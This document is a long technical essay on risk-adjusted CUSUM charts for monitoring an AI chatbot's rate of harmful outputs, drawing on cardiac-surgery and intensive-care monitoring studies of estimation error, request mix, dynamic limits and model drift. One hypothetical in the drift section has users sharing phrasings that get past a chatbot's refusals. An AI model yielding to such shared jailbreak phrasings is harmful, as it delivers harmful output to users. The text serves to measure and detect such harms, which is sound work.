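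A chart for cancer survival has the same skew. In *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, the simulated registry receives 3,750 patients a year, and the analyst sets the limit to give a 5% chance of a false signal within five years. When the estimated model was used for both the limit and the scores, the true chance averaged 5.7% over 1,000 Phase I data sets, but its median was 4.3%. More than half of the charts therefore had a lower chance of a false signal than planned, while a minority had a chance high enough to pull the average above 5%. When a smooth baseline was fitted to a risk that changed in steps, the average rose to 10.2% and the median to 8.2%. In a registry of that size, choosing the wrong form for the baseline distorted the chance of a false signal more than sampling error did.

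The conditional ARL is the one to plan for when a chart runs for a long time without its risk model being refitted, or when several charts share one risk model. Charts for ten products using the same underestimated harm rate would all raise too many false alarms, and an investigator who saw several signal in the same month might take that as confirmation of a real problem.

### Raising the limit with a bootstrap

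Gandy and Kvaløy, in *spcadjust*, describe a way to choose the limit so that the target ARL holds with a stated probability, such as 90%, for the sample the operator actually has. The method uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing one to imitate the luck of sampling. For a risk-adjusted chart it works as follows:

1. Fit the risk model to the n requests of Phase I. Find the naive limit, the one that gives the target ARL on traffic exactly like the Phase I sample.
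2. Draw n requests from the sample at random with replacement, keeping each request together with its outcome. Some requests appear several times and others not at all, so the number of harmful events varies about as much as it would between real samples.
3. Refit the risk model to this resample.
4. Calculate two limits for a chart that scores with the refitted model. One gives the target ARL on the resample's traffic, and is the limit an analyst would choose who had seen nothing else. The other gives the target ARL on the original sample's traffic, which stands in for the truth.
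5. Take the logarithm of the chosen limit divided by the required limit. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times.
6. Find the value p that 90% of these logarithms exceed, and multiply the naive limit by exp(−p).

In the resampling, the analyst knows the truth and can measure how far a limit chosen without knowing it falls short of the required limit. If one resample in ten gives a limit less than 80% of the required one, exp(−p) is 1/0.8, so the analyst raises the naive limit by 25%. Because step 4 scores with the refitted model, the method accounts for error in the scores as well as in the limit.

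In the normal-data simulations, the naive limit reached the target ARL in only about half the cases, and the adjusted limit reached it in about 90%. The adjustment only slightly increased the delay in detecting a real shift. The article reports similar results for logistic regression charts but gives no figures.

Resampling whole requests also protects against a risk model with the wrong shape, because neither the draws nor the ARL calculation depends on the model being correct. When Gandy and Kvaløy tested a chart designed for normal data on skewed data, the version that resampled from a fitted normal distribution missed its guarantee, while the version that resampled the data directly did well, especially with 500 past observations. This protection holds only while live traffic resembles the Phase I sample. Where users make repeated attempts, an operator should resample whole users instead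 of single requests, or the bootstrap will understate the uncertainty.

Gandy and Kvaløy put the method into spcadjust, a free R package that includes the log-likelihood-ratio CUSUM for logistic regression. Their example uses a version of the same cardiac records, with 1,769 operations in Phase I and a death rate of 6.1%, or about 108 deaths. For a target ARL of 10,000 operations, the naive limit was 5.065 and the adjusted limit was 6.157. On the logarithmic scale they recommend, one resample in ten therefore gave a limit at least 18% too low. They used only 50 resamples, so about five determined the adjustment, and another run could give a noticeably different limit.

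The adjustment raised the limit on the chart for improvement from 4.469 to 6.271, and one surgeon's results crossed the lower limit but not the higher one. Gandy and Kvaløy do not count this crossing as a true signal. The surgeon may still have improved, in which case the adjusted chart missed the improvement.

An operator who wants to keep a fixed limit can also use the package to find the ARL that the limit will achieve with 90% probability, and plan staff time for false alarms accordingly.

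### What the higher limit costs

Jones and Steiner suggested a simpler form of the bootstrap that finds the limit for each of many resamples and takes a value high enough to keep the target ARL in 95% of them. With 100 deaths and a target of 1,000, this raised the limit from 2.71 to 2.84. They warn that the chart will be slower to detect a real deterioration. Their results for different targets imply a delay of roughly 50 operations per unit of limit, so the increase of 0.13 would lengthen the time to detect a doubling from 110 operations to about 117.

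That estimate is probably too low, because 2.84 allows only for the spread of the limits. The limits for 100 deaths had a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 0.074, and 2.84 is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, the usual 95% point. The spcadjust adjustment was 1.09 for nearly the same number of deaths and a less strict guarantee of 90%. Part of the gap comes from the longer target in the spcadjust example, 10,000 operations instead of 1,000. But the run-length formula, with the estimated risks in the scores, still gives an increase of about 0.9 for Jones and Steiner's case. The formula overstates the increase somewhat, since it gives 1.4 instead of 1.09 for the spcadjust example, so the right limit is perhaps near 3.5. Detecting a doubling would then take about 150 operations instead of 110, with about two more excess deaths before the alarm.

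The higher control limit makes the chart slower to signal if the model happens to be accurate. Raising the limit by 1.09 roughly triples the in-control ARL of a correctly fitted chart, so the cardiac centre would have one false alarm per 30,000 operations instead of the 10,000 it wanted. The operator accepts slower detection in this likely case to avoid frequent false alarms if the model is inaccurate.

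*Reduction of the Effect of Estimation Error on In-control Performance* (2017) reports that changing the control limit with each patient reduces the effect of estimation error on a risk-adjusted CUSUM, though the error still matters.

All these figures come from simulation and resampling, not from counting false alarms on charts over years of use. The same gap exists outside medicine. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) find that factories often treat uncertain measurements as fixed in later decisions, and that there is less prospective evidence than model-based evidence where a statistical result has to support an action.

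Raising the limit works poorly when the past data contain very few events. For example, only 26 unsafe answers on self-harm are expected in 700,000 graded GPT-5.4 turns. On a chart with R = 2 and a naive limit of 4.5, the run-length formula nearly doubles the limit for a 90% guarantee. To detect a doubling of the harm rate, the chart would then need about 20 expected events instead of 9, or about 540,000 graded turns instead of 245,000. For a 95% guarantee, the operator has to allow for an estimate that is 32% too low, which gives an O/E of 1.48 even if the harm rate hasn't changed. The running sum tends to climb once O/E exceeds 1.44, so only an extremely high limit would restore the planned run length.

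The bootstrap also fails when there are only a handful of events. If Phase I contains three harmful outputs, about one resample in twenty contains none, and a logistic regression fitted to that resample has no finite constant term. An operator can combine related harms into one chart, label more past traffic, or begin monitoring early and keep updating the model with live data. Jones and Steiner recommend the last option when Phase I data are limited, provided the updates use only data from periods when the system was in control.

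## Does the chart stay reliable when only the mix of requests changes?

Even with a perfect risk model, a chart's false-alarm rate changes when the request mix changes. The scores adjust to each request, but the analyst calculated the control limit for one mix, usually the Phase I mix. False alarms therefore come sooner when requests are riskier and later when they are safer. When harms are rare, as they are for most AI systems, nearly all of this effect disappears if the operator counts expected harmful events instead of requests.

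### One limit for different patients

Tian, Sun and colleagues (*The impact of varying patient populations*, 2015) measured the effect using the UK cardiac records. They kept the risk model and limit fixed and calculated the in-control ARL for five patient mixes: all Phase I patients, the half with lower Parsonnet scores, the half with higher scores, and the patients of two individual surgeons. The ARL was 7,400 operations for all Phase I patients, 12,324 for the lower-risk half and 4,989 for the higher-risk half. A hospital that treated only the higher-risk half would have false alarms about two and a half times as often as one that treated only the lower-risk half, even though the risk model was correct for every patient in both.

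This difference is much larger than the remaining uncertainty in the ARL. The finer computations that replaced the first published figure of about 9,600 give values from about 7,323 to 7,400.

Five mixes are too few to show which feature of a mix matters. Wittenberg therefore described the mix with a beta-binomial distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and covers whole-number scores from 0 to 71, and calculated the ARL for 102,771 combinations of the parameters. The chart's limit gave an ARL of 7,500 for the Phase I mix, but the expected number of false alarms almost doubled in some of the other mixes. Mixes with the same average score had nearly the same ARL, whatever the shape of the distribution, and the ARL fell steadily as the average score rose. Charts tuned to small deteriorations were more sensitive to the mix than charts tuned to large ones.

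The real patient mix at the cardiac centre varied less from year to year than from surgeon to surgeon. The ARL ranged from 6,713 to 7,974 across the yearly mixes from 1994 to 1998, and from 6,063 to 10,759 across the mixes of individual surgeons. A limit that suits the whole centre can therefore be wrong for one surgeon. Similarly, a limit set on all of a chatbot's traffic may be wrong for one product or one group of customers.

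*Risk Adjustment in Clinical Procedures* (Loke, 2010) found smaller changes. Its simulated patients had an average risk of 25%, and the limit gave an in-control ARL of 100. When the mix became riskier, the ARL fell by 3 to 13%, and when it became safer, the ARL rose by 12 to 31%. The changes were smaller partly because the mixes differed less, with average risks between about 17% and 33%.

### Counting expected events instead of requests

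For rare harms, the deduction for a request is very nearly R − 1 times its expected risk, so between harmful outputs the sum falls by R − 1 per expected event. With R = 2, one request with a risk of 1% lowers the sum by about 0.01, and so do a thousand requests with a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the model is right, harmful outputs arrive on average once per expected event. The sum therefore behaves the same way per expected event whichever requests the events come from, and a limit of 4.5 gives one false alarm per 351 expected events for any mix of rare harms.

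The cardiac figures allow a rough test, though deaths in that data are not very rare. The average risks and the last column below are unpublished calculations, made by applying the cardiac risk model to the score distributions Wittenberg fitted and by splitting the fitted Phase I distribution at its middle to approximate the two halves used by Tian and colleagues.

| Patient mix | Average risk | In-control ARL, operations | In-control ARL, expected deaths |
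|---|---|---|---|
| Tian: lower-risk half | 2.8% | 12,324 | 350 |
| Tian: all Phase I patients | 6.4% | 7,400 | 480 |
| Tian: higher-risk half | 10.1% | 4,989 | 500 |
| Wittenberg: artificial low-risk mix | 3.2% | 12,434 | 400 |
| Wittenberg: Phase I mix | 6.4% | 7,500 | 480 |
| Wittenberg: artificial high-risk mix | 13.6% | 4,342 | 590 |

Measured in operations, the ARLs for the two halves differ by a factor of 2.5. Measured in expected deaths, they differ by a factor of about 1.4, and the sicker half now has the longer run. This happens because a fairly likely death raises the sum by less than an unexpected one, and some patients in the sicker half had risks above 50%. The lower-risk half, where the rare-harm approximation works best, is very close to 351.

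AI harms are far rarer than that. Even for a request with a risk of 1%, the approximation misstates the deduction by only 0.5%, so the remaining effect of the mix should be negligible. This follows from the algebra, and no one appears to have checked it on a deployed system.

The false-alarm rate per request still rises in proportion to the average risk. When a news event raised the chatbot's harm rate from 15 to 35 per 100,000, the gap between false alarms at a limit of 4.5 would have fallen from about 2.3 million requests to 1 million. This matters if the operator has a fixed number of investigators, who would have more than twice as many false alarms to look into for the same number of requests. An operator who wants a fixed ratio of false alarms to harmful outputs already gets it from the constant limit.

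### What a change of mix cannot explain

A change in the mix of requests affects how often chance clusters of harm push the sum to the limit, but it can't make the sum climb steadily if the expected risks are right. The average score is then negative at every level of risk, so the sum drifts downward in any mix. A sustained rise after the mix changes therefore means that the expected risks are wrong for the new traffic or that the system has deteriorated.

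This affects how to read an example in Loke's thesis. A risk-adjusted chart tracked the 30-day outcomes of heart-attack patients admitted to one hospital over three months. It signalled improvement at the 21st and 77th patients and deterioration at the 91st. A separate chart of the patients' expected risks began to change after the 76th patient and signalled a higher average at the 102nd. Loke concluded that deaths had increased because the patients were sicker, and that the hospital's performance was probably as expected.

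The outcome chart already deducts more for sicker patients, and in Loke's calculations a riskier mix shortened the ARL by at most 13%, so a riskier mix is a weak explanation for a signal so soon after two signals of improvement. A risk model with the wrong slope fits the sequence better, because it would overstate the risk of the early, healthier patients and understate the risk of the later, sicker ones. A real change in care is also possible.

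Wittenberg's simulated examples also need cautious reading. In each, something changes at the 201st patient:

- The odds of death double and the mix stays the same. The chart signals at patient 342.
- Performance stays the same and the mix becomes much riskier. The chart signals a deterioration at patient 349, which is a false alarm.
- The odds of death double and the mix becomes much safer. The chart doesn't signal.

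These are single runs, and the false alarm is unusual. The in-control ARL for the riskier mix is 4,342, so the chance of a false alarm within 150 patients of the change is about 3%, compared with 2% if the mix had stayed the same. The missed deterioration is more typical. Even with a limit lowered to suit the safer mix, the chart would take 296 patients on average to detect doubled odds, compared with 209 for the Phase I mix.

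Charting the mix alongside the outcomes, as Loke proposes, is still useful. In 2012, Loke and Gan, the thesis supervisor, published a joint scheme of this kind, which runs a second CUSUM on the expected risks to detect a rise or fall in their average. For an AI system, this second chart would take little extra work, because the operator knows the expected risk before the system answers and no one has to grade the output. A signal would mean that the old limit no longer gives the planned number of false alarms, and that the risk model now depends more on requests that were uncommon in Phase I.

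### Limits that follow the traffic

An operator who wants a constant false-alarm rate per request can let the limit move. Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, introduced this approach for surgery. The operator chooses α, the probability of a false alarm at each request given that none has occurred before. The in-control ARL is then about 1/α. The method works as follows:

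1. Start a large number of simulated charts, say 100,000, with their sums at zero.
2. When a request arrives, take its expected risk p from the risk model. For each simulated chart, draw a harmful output with probability p and a harmless one otherwise.
3. Update every simulated sum with the same scoring formula as the live chart.
4. Set the limit for this request at the value that only a fraction α of the simulated sums exceed.
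5. Compare the live chart's sum with this limit, and signal if it is higher.
6. Drop the simulated charts above the limit, replace them with random copies of the remaining ones, and go on to the next request.

The simulated charts use the same sequence of risks as the live chart, and their outcomes are generated from the risk model, so they show how high the sum would go by chance alone on this traffic. Because simulated charts that have signalled are dropped, α is the probability of a false alarm for a chart that has had none so far. The method needs no estimate of the past or future request mix.

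The dynamic limit rises when risky requests arrive and falls when they stop. Wittenberg's fixed limits give an idea of the range: keeping the in-control ARL at 7,500 required a limit of 4.06 for the artificial low-risk mix and 5.07 for the high-risk one. The dynamic limit also starts low because the simulated sums start at zero, so a chart restarted after a model release can detect an early deterioration sooner than one with a constant limit. However, false alarms can also begin immediately.

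Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, tested such limits in simulation with α = 0.005, which should give an ARL of 200. A chart tuned to doubled odds had an ARL of 234 with one observation at a time and 212 with three. They attribute the gap to the data being discrete, since the sum can take only certain values and the limit can't always cut off exactly the fraction α.

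Their simulated risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and AI harms would be more difficult to handle. For the chatbot with 15 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, an ARL of 2.3 million requests means an α of about 0.0000004. Among 100,000 simulated charts, an average of 0.04 would exceed the limit at each request, so the highest sum would set the limit, which is a very noisy estimate. The function *racusum_limit_dpcl* (2019), in a free R package, calculates these limits from 100,000 simulated charts by default, and would have this problem if an operator applied it request by request.

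The remedy is to update the limit once per block of requests, which the version by Franck and colleagues allows. With blocks of 10,000 requests, α becomes 0.4% per block and about 430 simulated charts exceed each limit. The chart can then signal only at the end of a block, but the extra delay is small because a doubling of harm takes about 60,000 requests to detect at this rate.

Keeping the false-alarm rate constant per request makes the chart less sensitive during risky periods, but the effect is slight for a large service. In the earlier example, with a limit of 8 and 100 expected harmful outputs a day, an exact calculation gives about one false alarm every 122 days, rather than the 97 from the approximate formula. If the traffic becomes twice as risky and the limit stays the same, false alarms come about every 61 days. Raising the limit by 0.69 restores the 122-day average, because the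 ARL grows roughly as exp(h). The chart then takes about 1.8 more expected events, or about 13 minutes of traffic, to detect harm at twice the expected rate.

A simpler alternative is to fix a limit for each unit and period. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, did this for hospitals in Bavaria. For each hospital, they simulated 100,000 in-control sequences, each with as many patients as the hospital treats in a year and with risks drawn from past patients. They recorded the highest value the sum reached in each sequence and set the limit so that only a chosen percentage of sequences, such as 5%, would exceed it. The limits were higher for hospitals with more patients or higher-risk patients.

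The procedure failed for hospitals with seven low-risk patients a year. Each patient had a risk of 0.56% or less, so more than 95% of the simulated sequences contained no harmful event. The limit was therefore zero, and under the signalling rule used, the chart signalled at every patient. Seven such patients have the same expected number of harmful events as only about a thousand chatbot turns at the rate of unsafe answers on self-harm. Separate charts for small customers or rare topics would have the same problem. Even where the limits worked, most charts for small hospitals failed to signal a real deterioration within the year.

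### Wrong risks produce wrong limits

Dynamic limits somewhat reduce the effect of estimation error because they require estimates of the risks but not of the mix. *Reduction of the Effect of Estimation Error on In-control Performance* compares dynamic and constant limits in simulations of several realistic scenarios, and estimation error had less effect with dynamic limits in all of them. The size of the effect still depended on the target ARL, the size of the Phase I sample and the rate of adverse events. Zhang (2015), in *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, reports the same results and a large reduction in the spread of in-control run lengths.

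Neither abstract gives the size of the improvement in the ARL. The improvement is unlikely to be large where the mix is stable, since Jones and Steiner found that most of the estimation error came from the overall event rate. Even with dynamic limits, the chart still needs several hundred events for an accurate baseline, or a bootstrap adjustment of the limit if there are fewer.

The simulated outcomes come from the same risk model as the scores. If the model's risks are 10% too low, the simulated charts contain too few harmful outputs, and the method sets the limit too low for the real traffic. False alarms then occur about twice as often as planned, much as they do with a constant limit. The simulation can't reveal the mistake because it uses no data on how often harm really occurs.

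Fu (2017), in *Some Issues Using Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum Control Charting Procedures*, points out that dynamic limits assume a surgeon of average performance. Surgeons vary a great deal, so a chart for one surgeon will probably miss its planned ARL. Fu estimates each surgeon's performance from past operations and adjusts the limits to it. This gives the intended number of false alarms, but it makes a poor surgeon's past results the standard for that surgeon. The same trade-off arises when several AI products share one risk model and one of them has always been worse than the model predicts.

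A change of mix can also introduce kinds of requests that were missing from the risk model's training data. Franck and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal. They trained and recalibrated it without any pictures of birds or aeroplanes, then charted its predictions against the correct answers with dynamic limits. The first 3,500 charted pictures also included no birds or aeroplanes, and the chart didn't signal. From picture 3,501, half of the pictures showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart signalled at picture 3,533.

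The network had not changed, only the pictures it received. The signal was still correct, because the network's probabilities were no longer accurate. In a harm chart, such a signal would look exactly like a deterioration of the AI system. The experiment is a single run, and the chart's limits were imprecise, because Franck and colleagues set α at 1 in 100,000 and simulated 100,000 charts, so on average only one exceeded the limit at each step.

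They ran four versions of the chart, each tuned to a different error in the probabilities. Their method describes an error by changing the odds:

new odds = δ × (old odds)^γ

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary risk-adjusted chart, and δ takes the place of R. Other values of γ change the slope, making predictions more or less spread out. In the experiment, the chart tuned to outcomes more frequent than predicted (δ = 2) and the chart tuned to predictions that were too extreme (γ = 1/2) both signalled. The two charts tuned to the opposite errors did not. An operator who runs only a chart for doubled odds could therefore miss an error in the slope that leaves the total number of harmful events unchanged.

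The slope charts need to be adapted for rare harms. With δ = 1, the formula changes every probability except 50%. A request with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would get a risk of about 1 in 100 under γ = 1/2, so the chart would be set to detect a hundredfold increase in harm. To test the slope alone, the operator has to choose δ and γ together so that a request of typical risk keeps that risk. If the typical odds are 1 in 10,000 and γ = 1/2, δ should be 0.01.

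## How do risk models go out of date, and how fast?

A risk model goes out of date when the relation between requests and harm changes after the analyst fits the model. In hospitals, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O/E) has drifted by roughly 2 to 8% a year, mostly because patients did better than the risk model predicted. Nobody appears to have published such a rate for an AI system, but within a month a new AI model can replace the one the baseline describes.

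### What changes

The overall level of risk can change. Suppose users share phrasings that get past a chatbot's refusals, and every kind of request becomes 10% more likely to produce harmful output. The ratio of observed to expected harms (O/E) is then 1.1 for all traffic, and the analyst can update the risk model by correcting the constant term of the logistic regression. But the chart is also meant to detect such a rise. Hospitals can tell an outdated model from a real change in care by comparing their results, because a fall in deaths at every hospital points to an outdated model, while a fall at only one points to better care there. An operator with a single AI system has no comparison group.

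The effect of one risk factor can also change while the others stay the same. For example, a chatbot might produce harm 10 times per 100,000 requests in English and 50 times in other languages, until better training cuts the second figure to 15. If two products share a risk model fitted before that change, one with 10% of its traffic in other languages would have an O/E of 0.75, and one with 60% would have an O/E of 0.38. The second product's chart would then be much less sensitive than the first's. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let a model's coefficients change over time and found that they changed unevenly. The effect of an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, but poor function of the heart's left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assigned them.

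A risk model may have no variable for a new kind of request. If a chatbot gains the ability to act on websites, a topic classifier may file the new requests under "computing" and assign them the old risk of 10 per 100,000. If their true risk is 100 per 100,000 and they grow to 5% of traffic, the harm rate rises from 10 to 14.5 and O/E reaches 1.45, just past the point where the running sum tends to climb. A widely used intensive care score had a similar gap. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* describes how French researchers had to add six variables, including drug overdose and the patient's location before admission, to make the score fit their patients.

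The harm definition or the classifiers may change while the AI system and its users stay the same. A developer might widen its definition of an unsafe answer on self-harm to include answers that fail to mention a helpline, and the count would rise immediately. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in medicine. Across 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers used at least ten methods of diagnosing it and checked patients at different intervals, so the reported incidence varied widely.

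A better input classifier can make a risk model just as inaccurate. Suppose the old classifier labels 10% of requests risky, with 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 among them and 10 per 100,000 among the rest. An improved classifier labels only the more dangerous half of those requests risky, with a rate of 180, and treats the other half, with a rate of 20, as ordinary. The total harm rate is still 19 per 100,000, but the old coefficients predict 14.5, so O/E is 1.31 and false alarms come nearly six times as often as planned. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about clinical measurements taken under a stricter protocol than the original ones.

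A risk model can also go out of date because the operator acts on it. Suppose the operator sends the requests it rates as risky through a stricter filter, which halves the harm among them. The true overall rate falls from 19 to 14 per 100,000, and O/E falls to 0.74. Harm from ordinary requests could then rise by 56%, from 10 to 15.6 per 100,000 of those requests, before the overall rate returned to the 19 that the chart treats as normal. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a clinical model's predictions describe patients whose doctors did not act on them, and that once doctors intervene, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* expects this problem to degrade the decision aid it plans to update, but doesn't measure the effect. An AI operator has an advantage over a hospital because it can rerun a sample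 of risky requests in a test environment without the filter.

### How fast hospital models have aged

The best-documented decline is that of the logistic EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which rests on three months of data from 1995. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011. The death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. They report that O/E fell from 0.76 to 0.37. (The rounded rates give 0.73 for the first figure.)

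Predicted risk rose because the patients' mean age went from 64.6 to 67.2 and the share who had only a coronary bypass, usually one of the safer operations, fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. The formula adjusted for these changes, but not for the fact that a patient of a given age and condition had become much less likely to die. Watching only the death rate, which fell by a third, would have missed almost half of the drift.

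The EuroSCORE still ranked patients well throughout: the chance that it gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived stayed between 79 and 85%. Developers of prediction models report this measure, called discrimination, most often, but it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. A risk model whose predictions are all twice as high as they should be has the same discrimination as a correct one.

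Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of kidney injury risk, each with a different statistical method, and tested them on the next nine years. All seven overpredicted the risk, and the overprediction closely followed the fall in the rate of injury, from 7.7% to 6.2% according to Van Calster and colleagues.

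The table puts these results on a common scale. The ratios for older UK patients are the yearly death rates in *Cardiac surgery in older patients* divided by the average EuroSCORE. The kidney row assumes the model kept predicting 7.7%. Its actual predictions probably rose, because the veterans grew older and more of them had diabetes or cancer, so the actual drift was probably larger than the table shows.

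| Patients | Years | O/E at the start | O/E at the end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, England and Wales | 2001–2011 | 0.76 | 0.37 | −8% |
| Heart surgery, UK, aged 70–79 | 2002–2016 | 0.65 | 0.28 | −6% |
| Heart surgery, UK, aged 80 and over | 2002–2016 | 0.63 | 0.29 | −5% |
| Kidney injury, US veterans | 2003–2012 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −2% |

The statistical method affects how fast a model goes out of date. In the kidney study, overprediction grew year by year for the regression models, but stayed small and steady for a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network. The methods diverged when the effects of individual risk factors changed. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports similar results for deaths within 30 days of admission, except that a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks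 the coefficients towards zero, drifted about as little as the random forest. An operator who already uses logistic regression could easily add this penalty, but would still need to update the model, because every method overpredicted more as the event rate fell.

An outdated severity score can hide intensive-care units that are doing worse than expected. The Dutch intensive-care registry ranks hospitals each year by O/E. For patients aged 80 and over, it had a version of the SAPS II severity score refitted to admissions from 1997 to 2003. O/E stayed within its normal range for about four years and then fell clearly below 1. In 2009 the old version rated 3 of 20 hospitals as worse than expected. After recalibration on data up to 2008, it rated 7 of the 20 as worse than expected.

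Drift can make a risk model predict too few deaths or too many. For SAPS II, the direction of the error has depended on when and where hospitals used the score. In 106 French intensive care units in 1998 and 1999, the original version predicted far too few deaths. More recent work generally finds that it predicts too many, and *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II* attributes this to advances in intensive care.

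EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%, but the model's performance did not change much. It predicted too many deaths from the beginning, with a quarterly ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) between 0.50 and 0.95. Each quarter had about 103 deaths, so chance alone would move a constant ratio of 0.73 between roughly 0.6 and 0.9, and most of the variation could be noise. The error probably came from using the model in a country with lower mortality than the 43 countries that supplied its data. A risk model that an operator borrows from another product can be wrong in the same way from its first day of use.

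None of these studies ran a CUSUM, so the effect on alarms has to be calculated from the run-length formula. At an O/E of 0.37, for instance, deaths would have to reach nearly four times their current rate before the running sum began to rise.

### How fast AI systems change

For AI systems, the available evidence consists of dates and harm rates, with no measurements of drift in a risk model. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues sampled, GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after 29 days, and by March 2026 the traffic came from GPT-5.4. A hospital's risk model might be four years old before anyone replaced it, whereas a baseline fitted to GPT-5.1 described a model that had a successor within a month.

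The harm rates moved just as quickly. The rate of hateful output rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in about three months, and a chart with the GPT-5.2 rate as its baseline, R = 2 and a limit of 4.5 would have signalled after about 40,000 graded turns. That alarm would have been useful because the rate had really risen. But if OpenAI had then accepted the new rate, every later alarm from the same baseline would have signalled the same rise again. Weekly rates also jumped within single deployments, so drift in AI traffic may consist of many small jumps instead of the slow slide seen in surgery.

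Such short intervals leave little time to build a baseline. To estimate the rate of unsafe answers on self-harm to within 5% in 29 days, an operator would have to grade about 370,000 turns a day. Estimating it to within 10% would still take about 93,000 a day.

Growth in users is a second source of change, because a service that spreads to new countries and professions receives requests from people unlike those in its Phase I data. The nearest equivalent in medicine is using a model in new hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) averaged 0.65, and the range expected for a new group was 0.23 to 1.89. The predictions were also too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk ones. AI requests may vary less than hospitals did during the pandemic,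 but nobody has measured this.

### From drift to a shelf life

Suppose the true risk moves against the model by a fraction g each month. After t months,

O/E = (1 + g)^t

and the time until O/E reaches a given value is log(O/E) / log(1 + g). The table gives this time for three values, with their effects on a chart with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5. The calculation is simple compounding and does not come from a published study.

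| Drift per month | Months to O/E 1.1 (false alarms double) | Months to O/E 1.2 (3.5 times as many) | Months to O/E 1.44 (sum climbs on its own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19 | 37 | 73 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 18 | 37 |
| 2% | 4.8 | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

If the observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) rises 2% a month, a chart designed for four false alarms a year would give about ten in its first year, most of them in the second half. The model goes out of date sooner for a large service with a higher limit. At a limit of 8, false alarms double when O/E reaches about 1.045, which takes a little over two months.

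If harm falls by 2% a month, false alarms become rare, but the chart takes longer to detect real increases. O/E reaches 0.9 after about 5 months and 0.8 after 11, and at 0.8 the chart needs twice as many expected events to detect a doubling of harm. After about 16 months O/E reaches 0.72, and from then on even a doubling does not make the sum climb.

The EuroSCORE's 8% a year is about 0.7% a month. A model that started out accurate and drifted at that pace would reach 0.9 after 16 months, 0.8 after nearly three years and 0.72 after about four. This agrees with experience in intensive care, where the Dutch model lasted about four years. Harrison and colleagues, who tested several scores in British units in 2006, put the time before recalibration at about three years. According to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, the Veterans Affairs system recalibrates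 its mortality model every year to allow for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes.

The clock starts before live monitoring does. If an analyst collects Phase I data evenly over ten months, the average request in the sample is five months old when the chart goes live, and at 2% a month O/E is already 1.1. A longer collection period therefore reduces estimation error but increases staleness. With D harmful events a month and a collection period of w months, the relative sampling error is 1/√(Dw), and the error from drift is about gw/2. The sum of their squares is smallest when

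w = (2 / (D g²))^(1/3)

With 50 events a month and a drift of 2% a month, the best period is 4.6 months. The sampling error is then 6.6% and the error from drift 4.6%, and changing the period would reduce one but increase the other. With 1,000 events a month, the best period is 1.7 months and both errors are below 3%. Operators who monitor rare harms therefore have both older data and fewer events, so slowing the drift matters more for them. They can do this, for example, by keeping the grader and the harm definition unchanged for the life of the baseline.

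Real drift won't happen at a constant percentage rate, and a release can make a risk model out of date in a day. The formula is useful mainly for a baseline that stays in use between releases.

### What an old baseline misses after an improvement

Suppose a chatbot produces harm 10 times per 100,000 requests and the operator adds a filter that halves the rate. Some months later an update silently disables the filter, and the rate goes back to 10. If the operator had refitted the baseline to 5, O/E would now be 2, and a chart with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5 would signal after about 180,000 requests, with about 9 extra harmful outputs. With the old baseline of 10, O/E is 1. The running sum drifts downward as it would if nothing were wrong, and the chart signals only by false alarm, on average after about 2.75 million requests and nearly 140 extra harmful outputs.

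Smaller relapses are even harder to detect, because the old chart's sum doesn't begin to climb until the harm rate reaches about 14.4 per 100,000, nearly three times the improved rate.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator promises. If 10 per 100,000 is still an acceptable rate, the old baseline is right and a return to that rate needs no alarm. But most operators would want to know that a safeguard had failed, and regulators or customers who had seen the lower rate would probably expect them to.

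Between 2002 and 2016, the death rate of UK heart surgery patients aged 80 and over fell from 8.9% to 4.4%, while their average risk predicted by EuroSCORE rose from 14.2% to 15.0%. If a hospital's death rate in 2016 had returned to the 2002 level, it would have doubled, but the hospital's O/E would have been 0.59, still far better than expected. On a chart using the uncorrected score, the sum would have begun to climb only when the death rate approached 20%.

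The improvement chart with R = 1/2 gives some protection. After the filter halves harm, the chart signals within about 230,000 requests at the same limit, prompting the operator to check whether the baseline still fits. Gradual improvement is harder to catch, because at 2% a month the chart's sum does not start to climb for about 16 months.

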